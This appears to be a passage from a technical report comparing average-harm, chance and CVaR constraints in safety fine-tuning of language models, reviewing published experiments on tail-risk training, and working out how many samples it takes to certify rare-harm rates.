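| $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)\le t$ | $\varepsilon t/u$ | $t$ | $t$ if $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, otherwise $\varepsilon t/\varepsilon'$ |

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call one problem a conservative approximation of a second if every policy that meets the first problem's constraint also meets the second's. A CVaR limit is a conservative approximation of the chance constraint with the same $t$ and $\varepsilon$. If scores have a maximum, a chance constraint can also be a conservative approximation of a CVaR limit. For example, the chance constraint that gave the bound of 14.5 is a conservative approximation of a limit of 15 on the worst 1%.

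A tail limit can look much stricter than it is. A limit of 0.2 on average harm allows 0.2% of outputs to score 100, and a limit of 15 on the average of the worst 1% still allows 0.15%. To guarantee at most one such output in a million, a developer would have to hold the average of the worst 1% to 0.01, which would rule out nearly all mild harm as well. Either a chance constraint with a threshold of 99 and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ or a limit of 99 on the average of the worst millionth gives the same guarantee without restricting milder outputs.

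Negative scores weaken these guarantees because safe outputs can then offset harmful ones. Without a floor on scores, a limit on the average guarantees nothing about severe outputs. A CVaR limit still keeps the fraction of outputs scoring above $t$ at or below $\varepsilon$, but no longer guarantees that higher scores are rarer. If no score is below $-L$, adding $L$ to every score makes them all non-negative, so a limit of $d$ on the average keeps the fraction scoring at least $u$ at or below $(d+L)/(u+L)$. With a floor of −10 and a limit of 0 on the average, up to 9% of outputs could score 100.

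The inverse of CVaR is the buffered probability of exceedance, the fraction of outputs in the tail whose average score equals a given threshold. Rockafellar and Royset introduced it in 2010 for the design of structures, according to *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018). *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) notes that it is more conservative than the ordinary probability of failure. With a threshold of 5, the buffered probability is 4% for both imaginary models, although 2% of Model A's outputs and 0.2% of Model B's exceed the threshold. In these examples, it equals the frequency of harm times the ratio of the harmful score to the threshold, which is 2 for Model A and 20 for Model B.

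A steeper penalty gives a stronger guarantee. Entesari and Fazlyab describe an exponential surrogate for a chance constraint, although they use a ramp in their main experiments. Applied to harm scores, it requires $\mathbb{E}[e^{b(C-t)}]\le\varepsilon$ for some $b>0$, and it follows that

$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge u)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,e^{-b(u-t)}.$$

With $b=1$, $t=5$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, a score of 10 can occur at most once in about 15,000 outputs and a score of 20 at most once in about 330 million. Exponentials are always positive, so even safe outputs with negative scores cannot offset harmful ones. But the largest scores dominate any estimate of the average exponential, and a five-point error in a score changes that output's weight by a factor of about 150.

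### What an ideal optimiser gives up first

The three ideal policies differ only in the penalty that they subtract from the reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\text{penalty})/\beta},\qquad
\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}\lambda C & \text{(average)}\\ \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{C>t\} & \text{(chance)}\\ \dfrac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\max(C-\eta,0) & \text{(CVaR)}\end{cases}$$

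*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the form of the ideal policy for average harm. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) derives the same kind of reweighting for yes-or-no properties of a text, though without a reward. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) and *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) give the CVaR form for generative models of images and other data. LARA picks the best of several sampled responses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that this method also comes close to the ideal policy as the number of samples grows, if rewards are bounded.

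To compare the limits, let $\pi_0$ be the policy that ideal RLHF would produce without a safety constraint. The RLHF objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$, so the ideal constrained policy is the one closest to $\pi_0$ among those that meet the limit. Suppose that on every prompt, 2% of $\pi_0$'s outputs are moderately harmful and score 10, 0.2% are severely harmful and score 100, and the rest score 0. The moderate and severe outputs each contribute 0.2 to the average harm.

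| Limit | Outputs scoring 10 | Outputs scoring 100 | Average score | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4 | 28 |
| Average at most 0.04 | 0.4% | 1 in 6 billion | 0.04 | 4 |
| At most 0.22% score above 5 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.04 | 4 |
| Worst 1% average at most 12 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.22 | 12 |
| Worst 1% average at most 4 | 0.4% | 1 in 6 billion | 0.04 | 4 |

Under the limit on average harm, the moderate outputs become five times rarer and the severe ones almost disappear. Removing severe outputs lowers the average with the least KL divergence, because they make up so little of the probability. Eliminating all of them lowers the average by 0.2 with a divergence of only 0.002, while the same reduction from eliminating the moderate outputs requires about 0.02.

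The chance constraint makes both kinds of harmful output ten times rarer, so one in eleven harmful outputs is still severe. The resulting policy has the same average harm and the same worst-1% average as the policy under the average limit, but it produces severe outputs about a million times more often.

A CVaR limit can produce either pattern. With a limit of 12, the best threshold $\eta$ is 10, so moderate outputs carry no penalty and stay at 2%, while severe ones become nine times rarer. With a limit of 4, fewer than 1% of outputs can be harmful, so the best threshold is 0 and the constraint is the same as limiting average harm to 0.04.

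The change between the two is abrupt. Tightening the CVaR limit from 10.1 to 9.9 moves the best threshold from 10 to 0 and halves the moderate outputs. Liang and Yu prove that, for costs, the function minimised to find the threshold can be non-convex, so it is not guaranteed to have only one local optimum. Gaps between scores are enough to make it non-convex. If no output scores between two values, the function is concave between them, so its minimum over that range is at one end. Wang and colleagues wrongly state that the equivalent function to maximise is strictly concave when the aim is to avoid bad outcomes, which would rule out more than one local optimum.

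Liang and Yu's remedy is a quadratic term that pulls the threshold towards a chosen value. In this report's notation, guaranteeing a single optimum for a pure CVaR objective requires a strength above $1/(4\beta\varepsilon^2)$, or 25,000 when $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$. At that strength, if the chosen value is one point off, their bound permits an error of 12,500 in the objective. Since the threshold is a single number, trying a grid of values would be safer for small tails. Their objective also mixes CVaR with the average, which would somewhat penalize the moderate outputs that a pure CVaR limit of 12 does not.

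A limit on the average has another advantage when severe outputs are missing from the data. Huang and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ before training, from responses the reference policy already produced, and then train the model once with that penalty. In one illustration they use 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Suppose a developer did this for the example above and the sample contained no severe outputs. With the average limit of 0.04, the estimate of $\lambda$ would hardly change, and the penalty would still suppress severe outputs if the scorer recognised them later. With the CVaR limit of 12, the sample's tail average would be 10, so the estimate of $\lambda$ would be zero and severe outputs would stay at 0.2%.

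This only works if moderate harm alone exceeds the limit. If the limit on the average were 0.3, the same sample would average 0.2 and the penalty would again be zero. The scorer also has to give the two kinds of output different scores. If its scale stopped at 10, both would get the same score, and the limit on the average would treat them alike, as a chance constraint does.

### Pooled and per-prompt risk

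In the example, every prompt carried the same risk. Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 produces a harmful response half the time and the others never do. The pooled risk is 0.05%, but the risk on each of those prompts is 50%. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the model satisfies a pooled chance constraint but violates a per-prompt one.

Average harm and the frequency of harm across a pool of prompts are the means of the per-prompt figures, so a limit that holds on every prompt also holds for the pool. Pooled CVaR is generally not the mean of the per-prompt CVaRs, and published methods differ in which they use. In RAD, Chittepu and colleagues draw the prompt and the response together and look at the tail of the combined distribution. For risk-conditioned fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over the responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. They say risk-averse RLHF has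 the same per-prompt objective, although that method's program ranks responses to different prompts together.

Pooled CVaR is never lower than the average of the per-prompt values. Writing CVaR as a minimum makes this clear:

$$\min_{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\eta+\tfrac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\mid x\big]\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\tfrac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\mid x\big]\Big\}\Big].$$

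The left side must use one threshold for all prompts, while the right side can use the best threshold for each. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) extends this property to all spectral risk measures. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) points out that quantiles lack it. If half of all prompts always score 10 and the other half always score 0, the pooled 1% quantile is 10 and the average of the per-prompt quantiles is 5. But in the example with one bad prompt, the pooled quantile is 0 and the average is above 0.

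If the harmful responses in that example score 100, the pooled CVaR at 1% is 5. The per-prompt CVaR is 100 on the bad prompt and 0 on the others, which averages 0.1. Spreading the same amount of harm evenly over all prompts would make both figures 5. The per-prompt average is therefore fifty times lower when one prompt accounts for all the harm, so a developer who wants to protect every user should limit the highest per-prompt value instead. Even if every prompt's CVaR meets a limit, the pooled CVaR can exceed it, just as a random mixture of two policies can exceed a CVaR limit that each policy meets.

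Per-prompt CVaR can also stay the same when a model becomes safer. If training cut the share of harmful responses to the bad prompt from 50% to 2%, the worst 1% of responses to it would still all score 100, so the prompt's CVaR would not change. The pooled CVaR would fall from 5 to 0.2.

Pooling also has a weakness, which is that it compares scores from different prompts. If a cost model is learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, all the scores for that prompt can shift by the same amount without affecting those comparisons. The pooled tail may then consist of responses to prompts whose scores happen to be shifted upward. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem for the average by requiring the trained policy to improve on the reference policy by a set margin, so that any shift cancels out. The same method would work for the average of per-prompt CVaRs, but not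 for pooled CVaR or a chance constraint with a fixed threshold.

### From one output to a million

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, a million queries produce one on average. With independent queries, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

The chance of two or more harmful outputs is 26%. Reducing the chance of any harmful output to 1% would require a probability of about one in 100 million per query.

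Large services need far lower failure probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times daily. Keeping the chance of any failure in a year to 1% would require a failure probability of about one in 36 trillion per query.

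In the example, the ideal policy under the chance constraint would produce about 200 outputs scoring 100 per million queries, while the ideal policy under the average limit would produce one per several billion. The average limit guarantees much less, since another policy with an average of 0.04 could produce 400 such outputs per million queries.

When queries carry different risks, Jones and colleagues calculate what they call the aggregate risk. If query $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of drawing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response in $n$ queries is

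$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

The sum on the right is the expected number of harmful responses. Wachi and colleagues use the same inequality for the successive steps of an agent's task. The sum remains an upper bound even if the outcomes depend on one another, whereas the product is valid only if they are independent.

Dependence between queries can greatly change both the chance of any harmful output and the number that occur together. With the one bad prompt in 1,000, a service should expect 0.5 harmful outputs per 1,000 queries. If 1,000 users each send an independently drawn prompt, the chance of at least one harmful output is 39%. If one user draws a prompt and sends it 1,000 times, the chance is only 0.1%, but about 500 of the outputs will be harmful if the prompt is the bad one. The expected number is 0.5 in both cases, and a model that passes a pooled limit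 in one case also passes it in the other.

Repeated attempts make the per-prompt risk more important than the pooled risk. If a prompt has a 0.2% chance of producing a harmful response, someone who sends it 1,000 times has an 86% chance of getting at least one. Repetition can also change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that a Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B when they drew few samples per query, but to more queries when they drew 1,000.

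Jones and colleagues therefore also consider the worst-query risk, which is the highest $p_i$ among the queries, and the behaviour frequency, which is the fraction of queries whose $p_i$ exceeds a chosen level. A limit on the worst-query risk is a per-prompt chance constraint on the queries that users actually send. A limit on the behaviour frequency is a chance constraint on prompts, with $p_i$ as the score. In the example with one bad prompt, the behaviour frequency at a level of 10% is 0.1%, and the worst-query risk is 50% once anyone sends that prompt.

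## Whether tail-based training produces safer models

The policies compared so far are those that perfect training would produce, and only experiments can show which constraint produces the safer model in practice. In experiments, models trained to improve their worst outputs usually have better worst outputs than models trained to improve the average. But several of the experiments changed other things besides the constraint, and "worst" usually means the worst 10% or 20% of outputs, which are far more common than the severe failures that motivate tail-based training.

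The case for tail-based training depends on whether it leaves fewer or milder bad outputs than a limit on average harm does, when average harm and helpfulness are the same. A method that lowers every harm score also improves the tail, but a developer could get that improvement from a stricter limit on the average.

### Penalising only unsafe responses

Peng and colleagues compared RePO, which penalises only the part of a harm score above zero, with Safe RLHF, which limits the average score. They also tested SACPO, which uses DPO to train on helpfulness preferences in one stage and safety preferences in another. Both base models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, had already been fine-tuned on instructions.

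| Base model | Method | Change in average reward | Average harm score | Harm score of 0 or less | Judged safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
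| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Models trained with RePO produced less than half as many unsafe responses as those trained with Safe RLHF on both base models, and their average reward was higher. The reward and harm scores in the table come from the same models that supplied the training signal. GPT-4o separately scored responses to about 520 prompts, and those scoring above 5 out of 10 counted as safe. RePO's lead of 21 percentage points on Alpaca-7B is about seven times the sampling error for that many prompts.

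The fall from 96% safe to 72% safe is mostly due to the choice of prompts. On 100 prompts from the same test set that the cost model scored, GPT-4o judged 94% of the RePO model's responses safe, against 81% for Safe RLHF. RePO kept its lead on unfamiliar prompts, but on 100 misleading instructions about physical safety, GPT-4o judged only 49% of its responses safe, against 22% for Safe RLHF.

An exception to the general pattern came when GPT-4o directly compared the two Llama models' responses to the 100 prompts from the familiar test set. It preferred each model's response 42% of the time. The RePO model's responses were safe more often (86% against 73%), but GPT-4o also had to consider helpfulness and detail. With Alpaca-7B as the base, GPT-4o preferred RePO's response 63% of the time and Safe RLHF's 18%.

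Peng and colleagues describe the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rule that ignores harm scores below zero, but the comparison doesn't isolate that rule's effect. For Alpaca-7B, they used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released, and for Llama, they trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. The table gives only one result for each method, so it doesn't show how much results might vary between training runs.

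A larger problem is that the limit on average harm was too loose to matter by the end of training. The limit was 0, and the Safe RLHF models finished with averages of −12.50 and −6.92. Once the average is below the limit, Safe RLHF reduces its penalty on harm, whereas RePO's penalty can never fall. Safe RLHF with a stricter limit might have closed much of the gap. The table gives slight evidence for this, since Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and RePO on Llama3.2-3B reached almost the same average harm and almost the same share of safe responses (90.6% and 91.5%).

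Peng and colleagues repeated one of their experiments on safety compensation with five random seeds. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, but only a few were under RePO. This experiment also used a loose limit, so it does not show how RePO compares with a strict limit on average harm.

### Changing the weights on the quantiles

The RAD experiments come closer to a controlled test because Chittepu and colleagues trained seven versions of Qwen2.5-3B with the same algorithm and changed only the weights on the quantiles of the harm distribution. They used BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained each version with three seeds.

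RAD's target was an improvement of 10 points, and Safe RLHF's limit was −10. The reference policy's average harm score was close to 0, so with equal weights the two methods had roughly the same goal. In the table below, the third column gives each version's reduction in average harm as a percentage of Safe RLHF's reduction. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged the RAD response less harmful than Safe RLHF's, equally harmful or more harmful on the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

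| Weights | Safe responses (± standard deviation) | Reduction in average harm (Safe RLHF = 100%) | HarmBench: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 100% | – |
| Equal | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 106% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% |
| Single quantile | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 52% | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% |
| Rising, linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 95% | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9% |
| Rising, power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 97% | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7% |
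| Rising, exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 106% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% |
| Rising, Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 104% | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5% |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 91% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% |

The CVaR version had the highest share of safe responses. Its average harm was worse than Safe RLHF's, but it reduced the average of the worst 10% of scores about 1.7 times as much as Safe RLHF did. A tail constraint is supposed to accept a worse average in exchange for a less harmful tail. Chittepu and colleagues report that the CVaR version was also less helpful, winning fewer comparisons on reward than Safe RLHF did. The versions with power, exponential and Wang weights roughly matched Safe RLHF on reward and were almost as safe as the CVaR version.

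Safe RLHF is a poor baseline for judging the weights, however, because it trains using PPO with a critic, while RAD uses REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, with two responses per prompt. The equal-weights version of RAD is a better baseline because it uses the same algorithm as the other versions and amounts to a limit on the average as long as no quantile gets worse. Comparing equal weights with CVaR weights isolates the effect of the constraint better than any other comparison between average and tail constraints.

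The result is inconclusive. The shares of safe responses were 0.92 and 0.97, but the equal-weights share varied so much between seeds that the difference is less than two standard errors, and one bad run could account for it. Chittepu and colleagues measured each version's tail with that version's own weights, so their results do not include the worst-10% average of the equal-weights version. Part of the CVaR version's advantage in the tail could therefore come from the change of algorithm.

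The single-quantile version, the closest to a chance constraint, did worst. Its results varied widely between seeds, and it did no better than Safe RLHF even on the quantile it was meant to improve. Neither this version nor the equal-weight version beat Safe RLHF's 0.93, although Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently give more safe responses than the baselines.

The HarmBench results are a useful check because neither the training data nor the cost model used that benchmark. The CVaR version won slightly more often than it lost, but the standard deviations across seeds were 7.8 points for wins and 6.6 for losses, so the two rates are indistinguishable. The Wang version won and lost almost equally often. The power and exponential versions had the clearest leads. With power weights, for example, RAD won 30.4% of comparisons and lost 20.7%, with standard deviations below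 3 points. Rising weights may generalise better than a sharp cut-off at the worst 10%, although with seven versions and three seeds each, some differences of this size could arise by chance.

### Training on the worst samples

Risk-averse RLHF differs from ordinary RLHF only in its selection of the worst samples, so ordinary RLHF is a natural control. Chaudhary and colleagues used both methods to train models from the same fine-tuned model, with the same reward model and PPO. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and two others were to continue online text without toxicity. They tested the models on the most negative or toxic prompts. The table gives the average reward on those prompts, where higher is better, with the standard deviation over three seeds in brackets.

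| Task | Model | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Film reviews | GPT-J, one seed | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

The improvement is many times the variation between seeds on the toxicity tasks, and about two standard errors on film reviews. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the GPT-2 model, but its run covered only 70% of the training data because of a server time limit.

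Risk-averse training made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Perplexity also increased with the degree of risk aversion. When Chaudhary and colleagues reduced the tail fraction from 40% to 30%, the average reward on film reviews rose from 1.57 to 1.74 and perplexity from 46.3 to 47.5. A further reduction to 20% added only 0.02 to the reward and another 1.1 to perplexity.

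Chaudhary and colleagues also found that risk-averse RLHF did better than ordinary RLHF across all prompts, not just the worst ones. They count this as an advantage, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because a method that gives up some average performance to protect the tail should not normally do better on both. The risk-averse models may have moved further from the reference policy. The training program adjusts the KL penalty $\beta$ to keep the divergence near a target, and in the risk-averse runs it measured that divergence only on the selected samples. Their higher perplexity would fit this explanation. If so, ordinary RLHF with a weaker KL penalty might have achieved some of the same gains.

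The test also measures a different tail from the one the method optimizes. It averages the rewards of responses to difficult prompts, so a model could improve on it while its rarest and worst responses to each prompt stayed the same.

### Changing only the tail fraction

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training on the tail changes how a model performs there. As baselines for their risk-conditioned model, they used risk-averse RLHF to train separate versions of Pythia-70M that differed only in the tail fraction. They then measured each version's performance over several tail fractions, with five seeds. The table shows results for two tasks, one rewarding low harm scores and the other rewarding positive film reviews. Lower harm scores and higher review scores are better.

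| Tail fraction in training | Harm, worst 20% | Harm, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 30% | −7.01 | −9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 50% | −5.75 | −9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 70% | −5.47 | −9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

The versions trained on 10% and 70% have almost the same average over the worst 80% of outputs, but their averages over the worst 20% differ by three points, far more than the standard deviation between seeds of about 0.2. This is close to the comparison at equal average harm that the RePO experiment lacked. The version with the better tail did worse on milder outputs. Excluding the worst 20%, the rest of the worst 80% average −9.4 for the version trained on 10% and −10.4 for the version trained on 70%.

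On film reviews, too, a smaller tail fraction improved results in the worst 20% but worsened them over the worst 80%. The pattern is regular, but the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.25, so the 0.10 loss over the worst 80% could be noise.

These results are limited evidence about safety. The harm task rewards only a low harm score, so a version that refused everything could do well, and the experiment provides little evidence about how much helpfulness was lost. The worst 20% of outputs already had a negative average score in every version. If zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones, as in Safe RLHF, much of the improvement came from lowering the harm scores of responses that were already safe. Liu and colleagues also did not train a version on the ordinary average. The nearest substitute is the version trained on the worst 90% of outputs, and it did worse than the others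 even over the worst 80%, which suggests that training did not find the best policy for its objective.

The risk-conditioned model did almost as well as versions trained separately for each tail fraction. Its worst 20% averaged −8.54 on the harm task, compared with −8.58 for a version trained specifically for that fraction. Liu and colleagues report similarly close matches for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When a separate judge, Gemma 4 31B, compared responses on the harm task, it preferred those of the separately trained versions slightly more often, between 52.5% and 56.4% of the time. These tests show that one model can serve several tail fractions with little loss in performance, but they do not compare tail-based training with training on the average.

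Liu and colleagues' gradient method usually did better than risk-averse RLHF at the same fixed tail fraction, so keeping only the worst samples seems to lose some of the benefit of optimising CVaR directly.

### Risk measures applied to each token

RSA adds a risk measure over the possible next tokens to SACPO's two-stage training. Zhang and colleagues built it on SACPO's code and kept nearly the same settings, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the risk measure fairly well. The numerical results come from R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 interactions, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model.

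| Method | Risky interactions recognised | Safe interactions recognised | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |
| RSA, entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |

With CVaR, RSA recognised nearly as many risky interactions as SACPO and raised far fewer false alarms. The entropic version recognised more risky interactions than the CVaR version but also raised more false alarms. Both are improvements in recognising risk, but a model that recognises risk well may still produce harmful responses.

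Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to compare text generated by trained versions of Alpaca-7B with text from the original model. They tested helpfulness with 129 harmless prompts and safety with 83 prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses. They report that RSA did better overall than Safe RLHF and SACPO, and that its harmlessness scores varied less within each category of harm. They conclude that RSA suppresses rare and severe risks. But the 83 prompts cover eight categories, so each has only about ten. A model with a 1% chance of a severe response on each prompt would have a 43% chance of producing none on the whole set.

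### The alternative of a stricter average

HC-RLHF, which limits average harm with a safety margin, shows how much a developer can gain without a tail constraint. Chittepu and colleagues used it to train Llama3.2-3B under five limits, with 72,000 prompts for training and another 4,000 for the safety test. They then checked on a large held-out dataset whether average harm was within the limit.

| Limit on average harm | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
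|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Each entry is a single run. The result is expected, because Safe RLHF targets the limit itself and the other method targets a value below it. With a similar margin, Safe RLHF might also have met all five limits. The 30 repeated runs without a failure are better evidence for the guarantee, and give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate.

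The trained cost model scored about 99% of HC-RLHF's Llama3.2-3B responses as safe. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and less harmful in 46 and more harmful in 29. HC-RLHF still limits average harm, so a method can outperform Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness without a tail constraint. When RePO or RAD also outperforms Safe RLHF, the tail constraint therefore may not be the reason.

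HC-RLHF and RAD can be roughly compared because both were tested on Qwen2.5-3B. Between 97% and 98% of HC-RLHF's responses were safe, about the same as the 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used separately trained cost models, and the zero point of such a model can shift between training runs. HC-RLHF's margin also penalises spread, so its constraint falls between a limit on the average and a limit on the tail.

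### Small models and common failures

The models in these experiments have between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, and the best-controlled comparison of tail fractions used the smallest. Larger models could respond differently. A model that rarely behaves harmfully before safety training produces few tail samples to learn from, which would make tail-based training harder. But a larger model may be better at producing responses that are both safe and helpful, so protecting the tail would reduce helpfulness less.

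These tests also measured common failures. Even the safest RAD version gave an unsafe response about 3% of the time, and the CVaR results cover the worst 10% or more of outputs. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a test like Peng and colleagues' GPT-4o evaluation, which used one response to each of about 520 prompts. A constraint that reduces common failures may reduce rare ones too, but these experiments could not have detected that reduction.

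A more decisive experiment would train the same model twice with the same algorithm, once under a limit on average harm and once under a CVaR limit, and tune the limits until the two resulting models matched in average harm and helpfulness. It would then compare how often each model produced severe outputs, using many responses per prompt and a judge not used in training. RAD already provides most of the code. The main difficulty would be generating enough samples to observe the rarest outputs.

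## How far rare harm can be measured and certified

An evaluator who draws $n$ independent outputs and finds none harmful cannot conclude that the model is never harmful. A model with a harm probability of $p$ produces such a clean sample with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$\bar p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if n independent samples are all clean, meaning that none is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm is about 3/n. The 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety benchmarks. Certifying that the probability of harm is below one in 100 takes 299 clean samples, below one in 1,000 takes 2,995, and below one in 10,000 takes 29,956. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur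 examined has 2,100 prompts. A clean run on it gives an upper bound of about one in 700, and a model that responds harmfully once in 10,000 times would have an 81% chance of a clean run.

To pass reliably, a model must also have a true harm probability well below the limit. If its probability is one in 100,000, ten times lower than a limit of one in 10,000, it still has a 26% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 30,000 samples. Allowing one failure at the same confidence requires about 47,000 samples. For the largest services, sampling enough before release is infeasible. A service with a billion queries a day would need a failure probability of one in 36 trillion, and certifying that would take as many samples as the service handles in about 300 years.

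### Exact intervals for a frequency

When $k$ of $n$ outputs are harmful, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to the responses to a single prompt. If $X_p$ is the number of harmful outputs among $n$ when the harm probability is $p$, the ends of a 95% interval solve

$$\mathbb{P}(X_{\underline p}\ge k)=2.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}(X_{\bar p}\le k)=2.5\%.$$

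The upper end, $\bar p$, is the highest harm probability at which $k$ or fewer harmful outputs would still have a 2.5% chance. The interval is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution, not a normal approximation, so it contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, however rare harm is. With 10 harmful outputs in 10,000, the estimate is 0.1% and the interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. With no harmful outputs among $n$, the upper end is about $3.7/n$. The rule of three gives a lower figure because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side.

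Comparing two models' harm rates takes far more data than bounding one model's rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that one model's harm rate is 0.5% when the other's is 1%. The same formula gives about 370,000 prompts per model for rates of 0.005% and 0.01%. An experiment on whether tail-based training halves the frequency of failures this rare would need samples of about that size.

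### Averages and tail averages

To certify a chance constraint, an evaluator only has to count violations. To certify a limit on average harm, the evaluator also needs to know how severe the unseen outputs could be. Suppose all $n$ sampled outputs score 0, the lowest possible score. Up to $3/n$ of the model's outputs might still be harmful, and if each could score as much as $M$, the average could be as high as $3M/n$. If scores have no maximum, a clean sample gives no upper bound on the average, because an output too rare to appear in the sample could be severe enough to push the average above any limit. The same reasoning bounds CVaR, the average harm over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs, by $3M/(\varepsilon n)$ when $\varepsilon \ge 3/n$.

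The table gives the 95% upper bounds after 30,000 outputs that all score 0.

| Quantity | Maximum score 100 | Maximum score 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a score above 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Average score | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Average of the worst 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the bound equals the maximum score, so the sample provides no information about that tail.

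General inequalities can give much looser bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, the alternative bound in the HC-RLHF test, does not account for how little the scores vary in the sample. For these 30,000 zeros and a maximum of 100, it gives an upper bound of 0.71 on the average instead of 0.01.

When the sample does contain harmful outputs, the precision of a CVaR estimate depends on how many of them fall in the tail. Chen and colleagues, in their work on conformal tail risk control, give a formula for the variance of the estimate. With $v=\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)$, it is approximately

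$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\max(C,v)\big)}{\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the excess over $v$ among the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs. Every other output contributes an excess of zero, so if scores vary continuously, the numerator is $\varepsilon\,[s^2+(1-\varepsilon)m^2]$ and the variance becomes

$$\frac{s^2+(1-\varepsilon)\,m^2}{\varepsilon n}.$$

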